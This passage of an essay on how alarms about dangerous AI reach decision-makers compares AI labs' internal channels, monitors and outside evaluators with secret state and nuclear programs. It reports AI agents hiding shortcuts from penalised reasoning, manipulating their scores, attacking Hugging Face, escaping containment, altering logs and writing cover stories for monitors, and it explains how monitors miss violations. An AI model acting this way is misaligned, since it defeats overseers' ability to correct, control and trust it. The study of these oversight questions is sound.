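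Google had a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other one. Cheng's quotation doesn't cover whether shortcuts also became more common when the reasoning was hidden, so we can't attribute the 26% rise to the penalty.

This resembles punishing human messengers in that penalising mentions of a problem makes them rarer but may not reduce the problem itself. China's "death ceilings" similarly gave officials a reason to report fewer deaths whether or not workplaces became safer.

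The comparison fails in other ways. An official who hides a death knows about it and fears for his job. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that penalised outputs become less likely, and Google's results don't show that the model was afraid or had decided to deceive anyone, so promising it protection from retaliation would achieve nothing. Officials also talk to spouses, keep old emails and sometimes confess after they retire. A model may leave no more candid record, although in this case Google could still find the shortcuts in its solutions.

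The fault is also easier to investigate in a model than in a government. Google could compare two similar training runs that treated the reasoning differently, but nobody can rerun the years before Chernobyl with less fearful officials. Once engineers know the cause, they can stop penalising written reasoning. But someone must first count the shortcuts the model leaves out of its reasoning, and if the team in a secret program forgot to do this, nobody outside could point it out.

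### Fewer human witnesses

AI systems increasingly do the research that people used to do. According to ai-monitor, Anthropic reports that models lead 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February 2026. For each day they work, OpenAI's researchers each direct an average of nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year.

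The pace of this change is uncertain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, and says that people remain involved even where AI has taken over parts of the work. AISI's letter to the prime minister also called it highly uncertain how far the trend will go. He read that passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) transcribes it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

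Where automation goes far, it removes people who might have raised the alarm. An engineer who builds part of a system herself sees odd results that never appear in a report. If she directs agents instead, she reads their summaries and may supervise more work than she can check. Suppose each person who works closely on a dangerous system has a 3% chance of noticing the danger and insisting that somebody deal with it. If 100 people work on the system and their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will do so. With ten people, the chance falls to 26%.

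Employees can also refuse instructions. A leader who wants to skip a safety test has to persuade the people who would run it, and some of them may resign or complain, as staff at several AI companies have done. An AI agent trained to follow instructions may skip the test without objecting. A program that replaces most of its engineers with agents therefore has fewer people who could witness dangerous decisions or resist them, but its leaders may see only a gain in efficiency and secrecy.

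### Monitors without careers

Automation also creates records that no human organisation has had, because a computer can store every command an agent issues and everything it writes. Chinese leaders had to send inspectors to bypass dishonest officials, but the director of an AI program could search the complete logs. An automated monitor can read them continuously, and it has no career or working relationships that delaying a project could harm.

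Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. A person working full-time would have needed about 4,000 years to review the transcripts at one minute each.

Ordinary security monitoring can also help insiders detect danger. On 28 July 2026, AISI's own security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents under test had taken harmful action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that AISI had turned off some of their safety filters. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and published an account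 a week later. Insiders caught a danger that testing had created, but only after the agents had acted.

OpenAI did less well in the same month. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own systems missed the break-in, and the company noticed only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that details of how the agents had communicated came out later and that members of Congress demanded action. A secret program might not get such a warning, because a victim of its agents might not know whom to contact.

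The monitors' accuracy is uneven. When AISI's testers used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning. OpenAI had found the opposite in 2025, when reading the reasoning helped. One plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted an innocent account of the behaviour in the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A human inspector who reads the managers' explanation before looking at the concrete may make the same mistake.

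Adding monitors helps little if they are copies of the same model, because they will tend to miss the same violations. In Bulgaria, by contrast, the classified press and the secret police employed different people.

People also have to review what the monitoring flags. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and an automated system flagged about 100,000 of their logs. People looked at about 50, or one in 2,000. If ten of the flagged logs showed something serious and the reviewers had picked 50 at random, they would have had about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the ten. They presumably looked at the most alarming logs first, which would give them much better odds. But another automated system probably has to do that ranking, so the director depends on it to put the serious logs near the top. China's reporting category for pneumonia of unknown cause would have had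 the same problem if doctors had reported every case that fit it.

### Who receives the alarm, and who can switch it off?

Developers could go further and design AI systems to report wrongdoing by people. In his essay, Kokotajlo asks whether a model should disobey its instructions and tell the public or the government if its makers stopped acting in humanity's interest, and which side it should take in a dispute between the company and the government. Developers would be reluctant to leave such decisions to a model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists "coaching whistleblowers" as an alignment failure alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Caution is reasonable, because a model that misread an innocent email could accuse thousands of people before anyone corrected it.

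A narrower design would let a model report only to a named recipient inside the program. Even if the model has no career to protect, the people who read its reports do, so the choice of recipient matters more than the model's honesty. If the reports go to the head of its team, that person can leave them out of the summary, as the Chinese prefecture's propaganda department did with complaints. If they go to the director, they will not help when he is responsible for the danger or would rather not know about it.

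The people in charge can also suppress an AI monitor's warnings more quietly than they could silence a person. A dismissed engineer can talk to a lawyer or a journalist, whereas an administrator can raise a monitor's alarm threshold or change its instructions in a few minutes, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Kokotajlo imagines a model whose research reaches a conclusion that is politically inconvenient for the people in charge, who must then decide whether to retrain it until it no longer produces that conclusion. They could also use AI against their staff. He expects companies to consider having AI watch the internal network and work out which employees might be leaking.

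The AI systems being monitored may also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技. The agents' reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Developers can make such interference harder by storing logs where agents cannot change them, but the company's administrators would still need access.

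Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. Monitoring also does little for accountability if the people it might embarrass can turn it off. Someone the director cannot dismiss would therefore have to hold a copy of the logs, approve changes to the monitors, and plant known violations to check that the monitors still catch them. Work on the system would also have to stop if the monitors did, just as the Navy refuses to certify a submarine whose records are missing. An internal safety office could do all of this in secret, as long as the director had no power over its budget or staff.

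## What have AI companies' internal channels done with alarms so far?

An independent safety office would still need employees willing to bring it bad news. The closest evidence of what happens to such employees comes from AI companies, which have unreleased models of their own.

A company has much less power over its employees than a state has. In Wuhan, police made a doctor sign a promise after he had warned colleagues about a virus. But an engineer who thinks her employer is reckless can resign, join a competitor and publish an essay about it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Company leaders also know that a warning they ignore may end up in a newspaper, which gives them a reason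 to take it seriously.

Speaking up can still cost employees a lot of money. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at any time, and they may then lose large future payouts. Companies also lack some strengths of the best state programs. For example, no AI company is known to have inspectors who can stop work, as the Navy does. A secret state program might therefore do better or worse than the companies have done.

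### Where employees can take a concern

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late-2025 article, describes the policy as general, with few specific guarantees for employees who use it. Concerns go through the company's legal team, which would also have to respond for OpenAI in any resulting dispute, so the people who receive a report have a reason to hope it is wrong.

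Anthropic published a full whistleblowing policy soon after Transformer's article appeared. Before that, it had a narrower channel under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards a more capable model needs. The October 2024 version let staff anonymously report possible breaches of those rules to a designated officer. The company promised to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to provide a route to the board for complaints about the officer. The route to the board is an advantage over a channel with a single recipient, but the channel covered only breaches of the rules, so an engineer who noticed a danger the rules didn't mention had no breach to report.

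A written policy is weak evidence of how well a channel works. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. He wants companies to publish how often employees use these channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer interviewed him. Another company, which Koch did not name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

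Some employees of leading AI companies told campaigners in 2025 that they did not know or trust their employer's procedures for raising concerns. One felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected to be subtly penalized, rather than fired, for using them. These are a few anonymous remarks and may not be typical, but a channel can fail simply because people don't know about it. China's reporting category for unexplained pneumonia failed largely because doctors had never heard of it.

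### OpenAI's disputes in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company needed better protection for its model weights and research secrets against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports his claim that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for going to the board and called his worry about Chinese spying racist and unconstructive. It also reports his claim that, before OpenAI dismissed him, interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

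Press reports gave a different reason for the dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to Silicon UK, the company had carried out an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner has said that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. Office politics is a third possible explanation, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

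If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he went around his managers to warn the board, and the company punished him for doing so. Colleagues who heard about it would be less likely to do the same. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company may dismiss a troublesome employee for a real breach it would forgive in someone else.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, could easily reach the company's leaders. He resigned in May 2024, saying he had been disagreeing with them and accusing the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI* that Leike also said his team had been starved of resources. A hotline would not have helped Leike, because the leaders already knew what he thought and set different priorities. They either did not believe his warning or did not act on it.

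OpenAI dissolved the team and, later that month, announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Altman was to help lead it, so he would be examining his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

In May 2024 the public also learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers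 saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were held back by their confidentiality agreements or had little specific evidence.

An agreement that silences former employees makes it safer for a manager to ignore an internal warning, although employees can still give one. Threats to complain or protest made Chinese county officials more responsive, but employees who have signed away the right to speak can no longer make a comparable threat.

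In July 2024 insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its reporting policy three months later. The sequence suggests that outside pressure improved the internal channel, though the company might have published the policy anyway. That August, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on research at the company into AI's risks.

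### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's leaders acted on alarms in the summer of 2026. On 18 August the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

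Two events led to these measures: the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had learned about from the victim, and tests indicating that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests are good evidence for internal channels, because testers noticed the danger in a model that was not yet on sale and reported it, and leaders believed them and gave up valuable training time. But the tests came soon after a public embarrassment, so we can't tell whether they would have led to the measures on their own.

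In September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It had been reviewing its agents' past activity and telling the affected organisations what it found. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when an unreleased research model escaped a restricted training environment and the emergency switch that should have stopped it failed. The company's leaders responded within days, which is fast for an organisation that loses money whenever it stops training. But it took a real escape for them to discover that the switch did not work, which they could have learned earlier from a drill.

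Anthropic also delayed pre-training (the first and longest phase of building a model) for a recent system to allow for more security, a spokesperson told Mills. The public doesn't know whose warning led to the delay, so this example shows that the leaders were willing to act but not how the information reached them. Similar decisions may never have become public.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly split up the work of its preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks across the company, and gave senior staff in separate teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the company denied that it had disbanded the team and described the staff cuts as "streamlining" before its sale of shares to the public. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. The Next Web's *OpenAI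 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated employees.

Under this reorganisation, risk assessors who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But if they also answer to a manager with a launch date to meet, they will depend on the people they check, as NASA's safety offices did.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers saw the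 hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a personal estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

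An internal channel could hardly have done more with this warning. People inside Anthropic had noticed the danger and discussed it openly, and a senior staff member believed in it enough to say so under his own name. The disagreement was about how to respond, with Hubinger staying to work on the problem and Coxon objecting that private companies should not make this decision alone. Better reporting inside Anthropic also would not change what the company expects OpenAI to do.

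David Robinson resigned a few weeks later, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, saying it rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

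Robinson's criticism applies mainly to the first stage, noticing. A company that releases a system, looks for problems and then adds safeguards will often learn of a danger from the damage it causes, which is too late if the damage is permanent.

Resignations can inform the public, but they also leave fewer worried people inside to raise the next alarm. If 20 people on a team of 100 are seriously worried and half of them resign, the worried share of the team falls from 20% to 11%, or to 10% if the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with its pace. A chief executive who surveyed the team before and after would find that confidence had risen, although the systems were no safer.

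### Three dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records on the Hugging Face attack. A METR researcher had earlier tested Anthropic's monitoring. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained themselves in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees that they also posted online.

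| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
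| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Access to an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said he got his reason only verbally, without details of what he had said or when. All three denied giving *The Information* the material for its 1 September article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also complained of rumours inside OpenAI about a board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them.

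OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI had not disclosed the specific reasons for the firings, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

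Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence who is right. A company that shows its records to an outside evaluator still has secrets to protect, and an employee who is friendly with the evaluator might reveal more than the company agreed to share. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish without invading someone's privacy, but its public statements are too vague to check. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

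OpenAI had already acknowledged the danger that most worried the three. Korbak and Balesni had both studied whether people can follow a model's written reasoning, and their letter warned that this was becoming harder. It quoted a member of OpenAI's leadership who had said much the same in public. OpenAI said it agreed with all of the letter's recommendations, including a halt to developments that would make models harder to monitor. So the warning had passed the first three stages, at least in public, but it was not yet clear whether OpenAI would act on it.

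The greater risk is that the dismissals will discourage future warnings. Suppose an engineer expects to receive shares worth $2 million, and thinks she has a 2% chance of losing her job, and the shares with it, if she raises a concern. Her expected cost of speaking up is $40,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $200,000. This happens even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, as long as she cannot tell how her conduct differs from that of the people it dismissed. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

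They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. That has not happened. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

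### What insiders told Axios

The broadest evidence on what employees think comes from an Axios article of 24 November 2026, for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

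Some of the insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said the executives were out of touch with the risks.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that the unreleased models were hard to control.

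The two dozen anonymous sources are few compared with the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But what the sources said about the models agrees with what the British government's testers found about monitoring, and with what Hubinger had written under his own name.

The executives had probably heard these warnings. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, and he quoted an essay on the subject by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The employees who called executives out of touch may have meant that they lacked specific information. A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still not know what a particular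 model did in a test last week, or how thin the evidence was for the safeguard meant to prevent it. Internal channels exist to supply such details, and the complaint suggests that at these companies they often do not.

People at both companies were also debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also make the executives depend even more on reports from their own staff.

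## Can cleared outsiders examine a secret program without exposing it?

A company that keeps its strongest models to itself could still show them to outsiders who agree to keep its secrets. Governments have long used such cleared outsiders to check secret programs. In one well-documented case, engineers inside the American nuclear weapons program warned for 16 years that some weapons might go off by accident. The last of the most dangerous weapons came off alert within weeks of a Senate hearing.

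### What the engineers at Sandia knew

American nuclear weapons were involved in 31 serious accidents between 1950 and 1968. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding at full strength. Even weapon designers knew little about these accidents. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which builds the electrical and safety systems of nuclear weapons, later said he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the reports.

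In 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, the Pentagon set numerical safety standards, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces. They limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in any fire or crash. Designers had promised "one in a million" for years with little evidence. Bill Stevens, Sandia's first head of nuclear safety, noticed that they often didn't say what the figure applied to. If it meant one in a million per weapon, the risk across a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons was about one in 100.

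Sandia's safety engineers began burning, crushing and baking weapon parts to see how they failed. Heat could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, so current might reach parts the designers had thought were isolated. By 1972 Sandia had a remedy in which two switches, called strong links, block the firing circuit. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, breaks early in a fire and disables the circuit. Designers could also use a new explosive that was much less likely to go off in a crash, though it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound.

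Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, read the accident reports and was horrified. He required the new switches in every new design and refused to approve weapons without them, but he had no such power over weapons the armed forces already held. In 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's managers to press for the older weapons to be repaired or retired. Some managers objected that this would suggest Sandia had made mistakes. Peurifoy and Fowler then briefed a general at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that oversaw the laboratories, but he did nothing. Fowler then put the warning in a letter. Peurifoy recalled "fireworks" in Washington, because officials could no longer plausibly deny that they knew. Until then, they had behaved like the manager in Joseph and Poznansky's model who prefers not to be told.

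Officials responded by commissioning studies. By 1990 Sandia's engineers had briefed about 5,000 people, roughly a third of them from outside the laboratory, and had shown them the charred circuit boards. Meanwhile the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to refit some weapons as long as this took no money from new ones. Refitting of one widely used bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of funds. Eric Schlosser, who interviewed Peurifoy for the history *Command and Control* (2013), puts the cost of a refit at about $100,000 per weapon.

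The military had some reasons for resisting. In the 1960s, a safety device on a submarine warhead had worked so badly that the Navy had to replace every one of those warheads. Serious accidents had also become rare after bombers stopped flying constant armed patrols in 1968. But in September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground in North Dakota, and only the direction of the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The head of another weapons laboratory later told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

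### How the warning reached someone who would act

Two official reviews agreed with the engineers. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that the government had known how to make the weapons safer in 1973 but had not begun until 1984. In 1988 the Energy Department, which had inherited the laboratories, asked Gordon Moe to lead another review. Moe had been a Sandia engineer and a White House adviser, but he was by then a private consultant, so no general could damage his career. He warned that attention to safety had waned. He presented his findings around the Pentagon, but by his account "nothing much happened".

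The warning moved faster once a politician took it up. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, and Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Glenn told the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not known of the problem. Watkins insisted that a report to President George H. W. Bush include the laboratory directors' worries about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried on alert. Bush heard about them in January 1990, according to the Roanoke Times (1990), which reprinted a *Washington Post* story. On 23 May the laboratory directors told a Senate subcommittee that the missiles should come off the alert bombers. Their testimony was unplanned and seemed to surprise both departments. The Air Force answered that the SRAM-A was safe. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December.

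The press learned that week of another faulty weapon, which insiders had already dealt with. In 1988 they had discovered that a nuclear artillery shell, the W-79, might go off if struck hard in a sensitive spot. Officials quickly ordered troops not to move the shells and secretly sent out repair teams, according to a CBS radio broadcast archived by Past Daily. Cheney denied that the shells had ever endangered American bases (*Bases weren't threatened by artillery shells, Cheney says*, Stars and Stripes, 1990). The shells and the missiles had the same owners and were kept under the same secrecy. Officials may have handled the W-79 differently because it had one newly discovered defect with a quick repair, whereas fixing the older bombs and missiles meant admitting that thousands of weapons had been below standard for years.

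### The Drell panel

The armed services committees of the House and Senate then wanted an independent review. The House committee recruited three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, the Nobel laureate Charles Townes, and John Foster, who had run a weapons laboratory and held a senior Pentagon post. Watkins promised them his department's full cooperation. The physicists could read the secret files, but the officials whose decisions they were judging had not chosen them.

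Drell, Foster and Townes reported in December 1990 that serious problems known for at least a decade had "remained unattended for so many years". Only 52% of the stockpile had Sandia's safety switches, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their report. The warhead on the SRAM-A worried them most.

The panel blamed the delay partly on who did the checking. Two existing groups reviewed each weapon's safety, but the service that would use the weapon always chaired both, and most members usually reported to that service. The panel proposed "red teams" of specialists who would look for dangers in each weapon. The two laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, would examine each other's work. If a red team could not settle a dispute with the designers, it could take it to the defense and energy secretaries. The panel also wanted the designers to prove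 that a weapon was safe, as the Navy's submarine builders must, so that a lack of evidence of danger would no longer count as reassurance.

The three physicists showed how much an examiner can publish without giving away a design. They put their discussion of individual weapons in a secret section and released the rest. The public part explains why the Trident II submarine missile raised safety questions. Its warheads sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and they did not contain the safer explosive. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it, an explosion might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear blast. The panel also reported that a safer warhead would mean giving up about a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or a modest amount of explosive power. This was enough for members of Congress to weigh the choice, but not enough for a foreign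 engineer to build a warhead.

The panel's influence is harder to judge. Cheney had taken the SRAM-A off alert before the panel reported. The Cold War was also ending, so the military needed fewer weapons and could retire old ones more easily. By the mid-1990s, retirements had helped to resolve most of the panel's concerns, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The panel could not order changes, and the Navy kept the Trident warhead with its original type of explosive. A British minister told the House of Lords that all three physicists had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991).

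The case is still useful evidence about scrutiny by cleared outsiders. Insiders discovered the danger and invented the remedy before any outsider was involved. Their warning stalled because the people who could act on it answered to the organisation that would have to pay for the remedy. Peurifoy stayed at Sandia throughout. If he had resigned to campaign, he would have lost his clearance and his access to the evidence. He needed an ally who could see the secrets but did not depend on the military, and it took him 15 years to find one.

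### Britain's Windscale fire

Britain kept closer control of its inquiry after a fire on 10 October 1957 at Windscale, a reactor site that served the nuclear weapons program. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, set up an internal inquiry under Sir William Penney, who had led the British atomic bomb project. His committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and reported to the Authority's chairman on 26 October, only 16 days after the fire, according to an introduction to the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

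The public did not see the full report until January 1988. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan gave Parliament what he called a "less technical version", along with comments from independent medical experts on the health risks (Hansard, 1957). Government papers released 30 years later showed that he had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a news broadcast. Macmillan also had to consider diplomacy, as he had just restored good relations with Washington when he had to decide what to do with Penney's report, according to Sun's account of the fire.

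The government maintained in 1988 that the newly released papers said nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard (1988)). That could be true even if the rewriting mattered, because readers of the rewritten version might have learned why the reactor burned without learning how badly the Authority had managed it. In 1957 Macmillan referred to "deficiencies in organisation" and asked an industrialist, Sir Alexander Fleck, to suggest remedies. When the leader of the opposition asked whether Fleck's reports would be published, Macmillan promised only to consider it.

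One member of Parliament suggested a standing committee of independent scientists who could investigate accidents and give the public the facts. Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority "in one way or another". He had chosen Fleck for his general scientific knowledge. The United States had two competing warhead laboratories and university physicists who had held clearances for years, so Congress could find examiners who understood bombs. A secret AI program that hired everyone capable of judging its models would likewise leave its government with no independent experts to examine it.

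### What American overseers may see, and what they miss

The United States also has permanent overseers for secret programs. Inspectors general audit and investigate from inside each department. The intelligence committees of Congress receive classified briefings, and employees with clearances can take complaints to either. On paper, their access is wide. An April 2017 directive gives the Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence activities, however secret, and forbids agency heads to punish people who report questionable ones. *DoD* (2017), a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, observed that outsiders could not tell how well this worked.

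Clearances and legal authority have often failed to produce oversight. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had impeded oversight by Congress and the agency's own inspector general while it secretly detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Committee members had clearances and a legal right to ask about the program, but they could not do so because they did not know it existed. The agency first briefed the full committee in September 2006, years after the program began and hours before President George W. Bush disclosed it.

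Official complaint routes have also failed some of the people who used them. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, took concerns about a surveillance program to an inspector general and to congressional staff. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. It dropped those charges in 2011 when he admitted a minor offence. Drake broke the rules he had agreed to, but colleagues who watched his case had little reason to trust the official route.

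The Energy Department's weapons plants show what happens when there is no outside examiner. Congress had decided in the 1950s to keep military reactors apart from civilian ones, so the department alone oversaw their safety. Plant workers told a House panel in 1987 that private managers had ignored several of their warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. The following year, auditors working for Congress published dozens of internal memos and reports. Physics Today said they had "shattered the silence". The department already had plenty of written warnings, but they caused little alarm until outsiders read them.

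AI will probably make this oversight harder. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* argues that Congress already has too few staff and too little expertise to check secret programs, and that courts mostly defer to the president. Even the officials who use an AI system may not understand how it reached its advice. The article suggests a law requiring reports to Congress on risky military and intelligence uses of AI, or a joint committee with permanent technical staff. It also counts allied governments and technology companies as possible checks, because the government needs their help and they can refuse it. The article assumes that these overseers will be able to interpret what they find.

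### What AI laws require of models kept inside

California went further than most governments with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model before anyone sells it.

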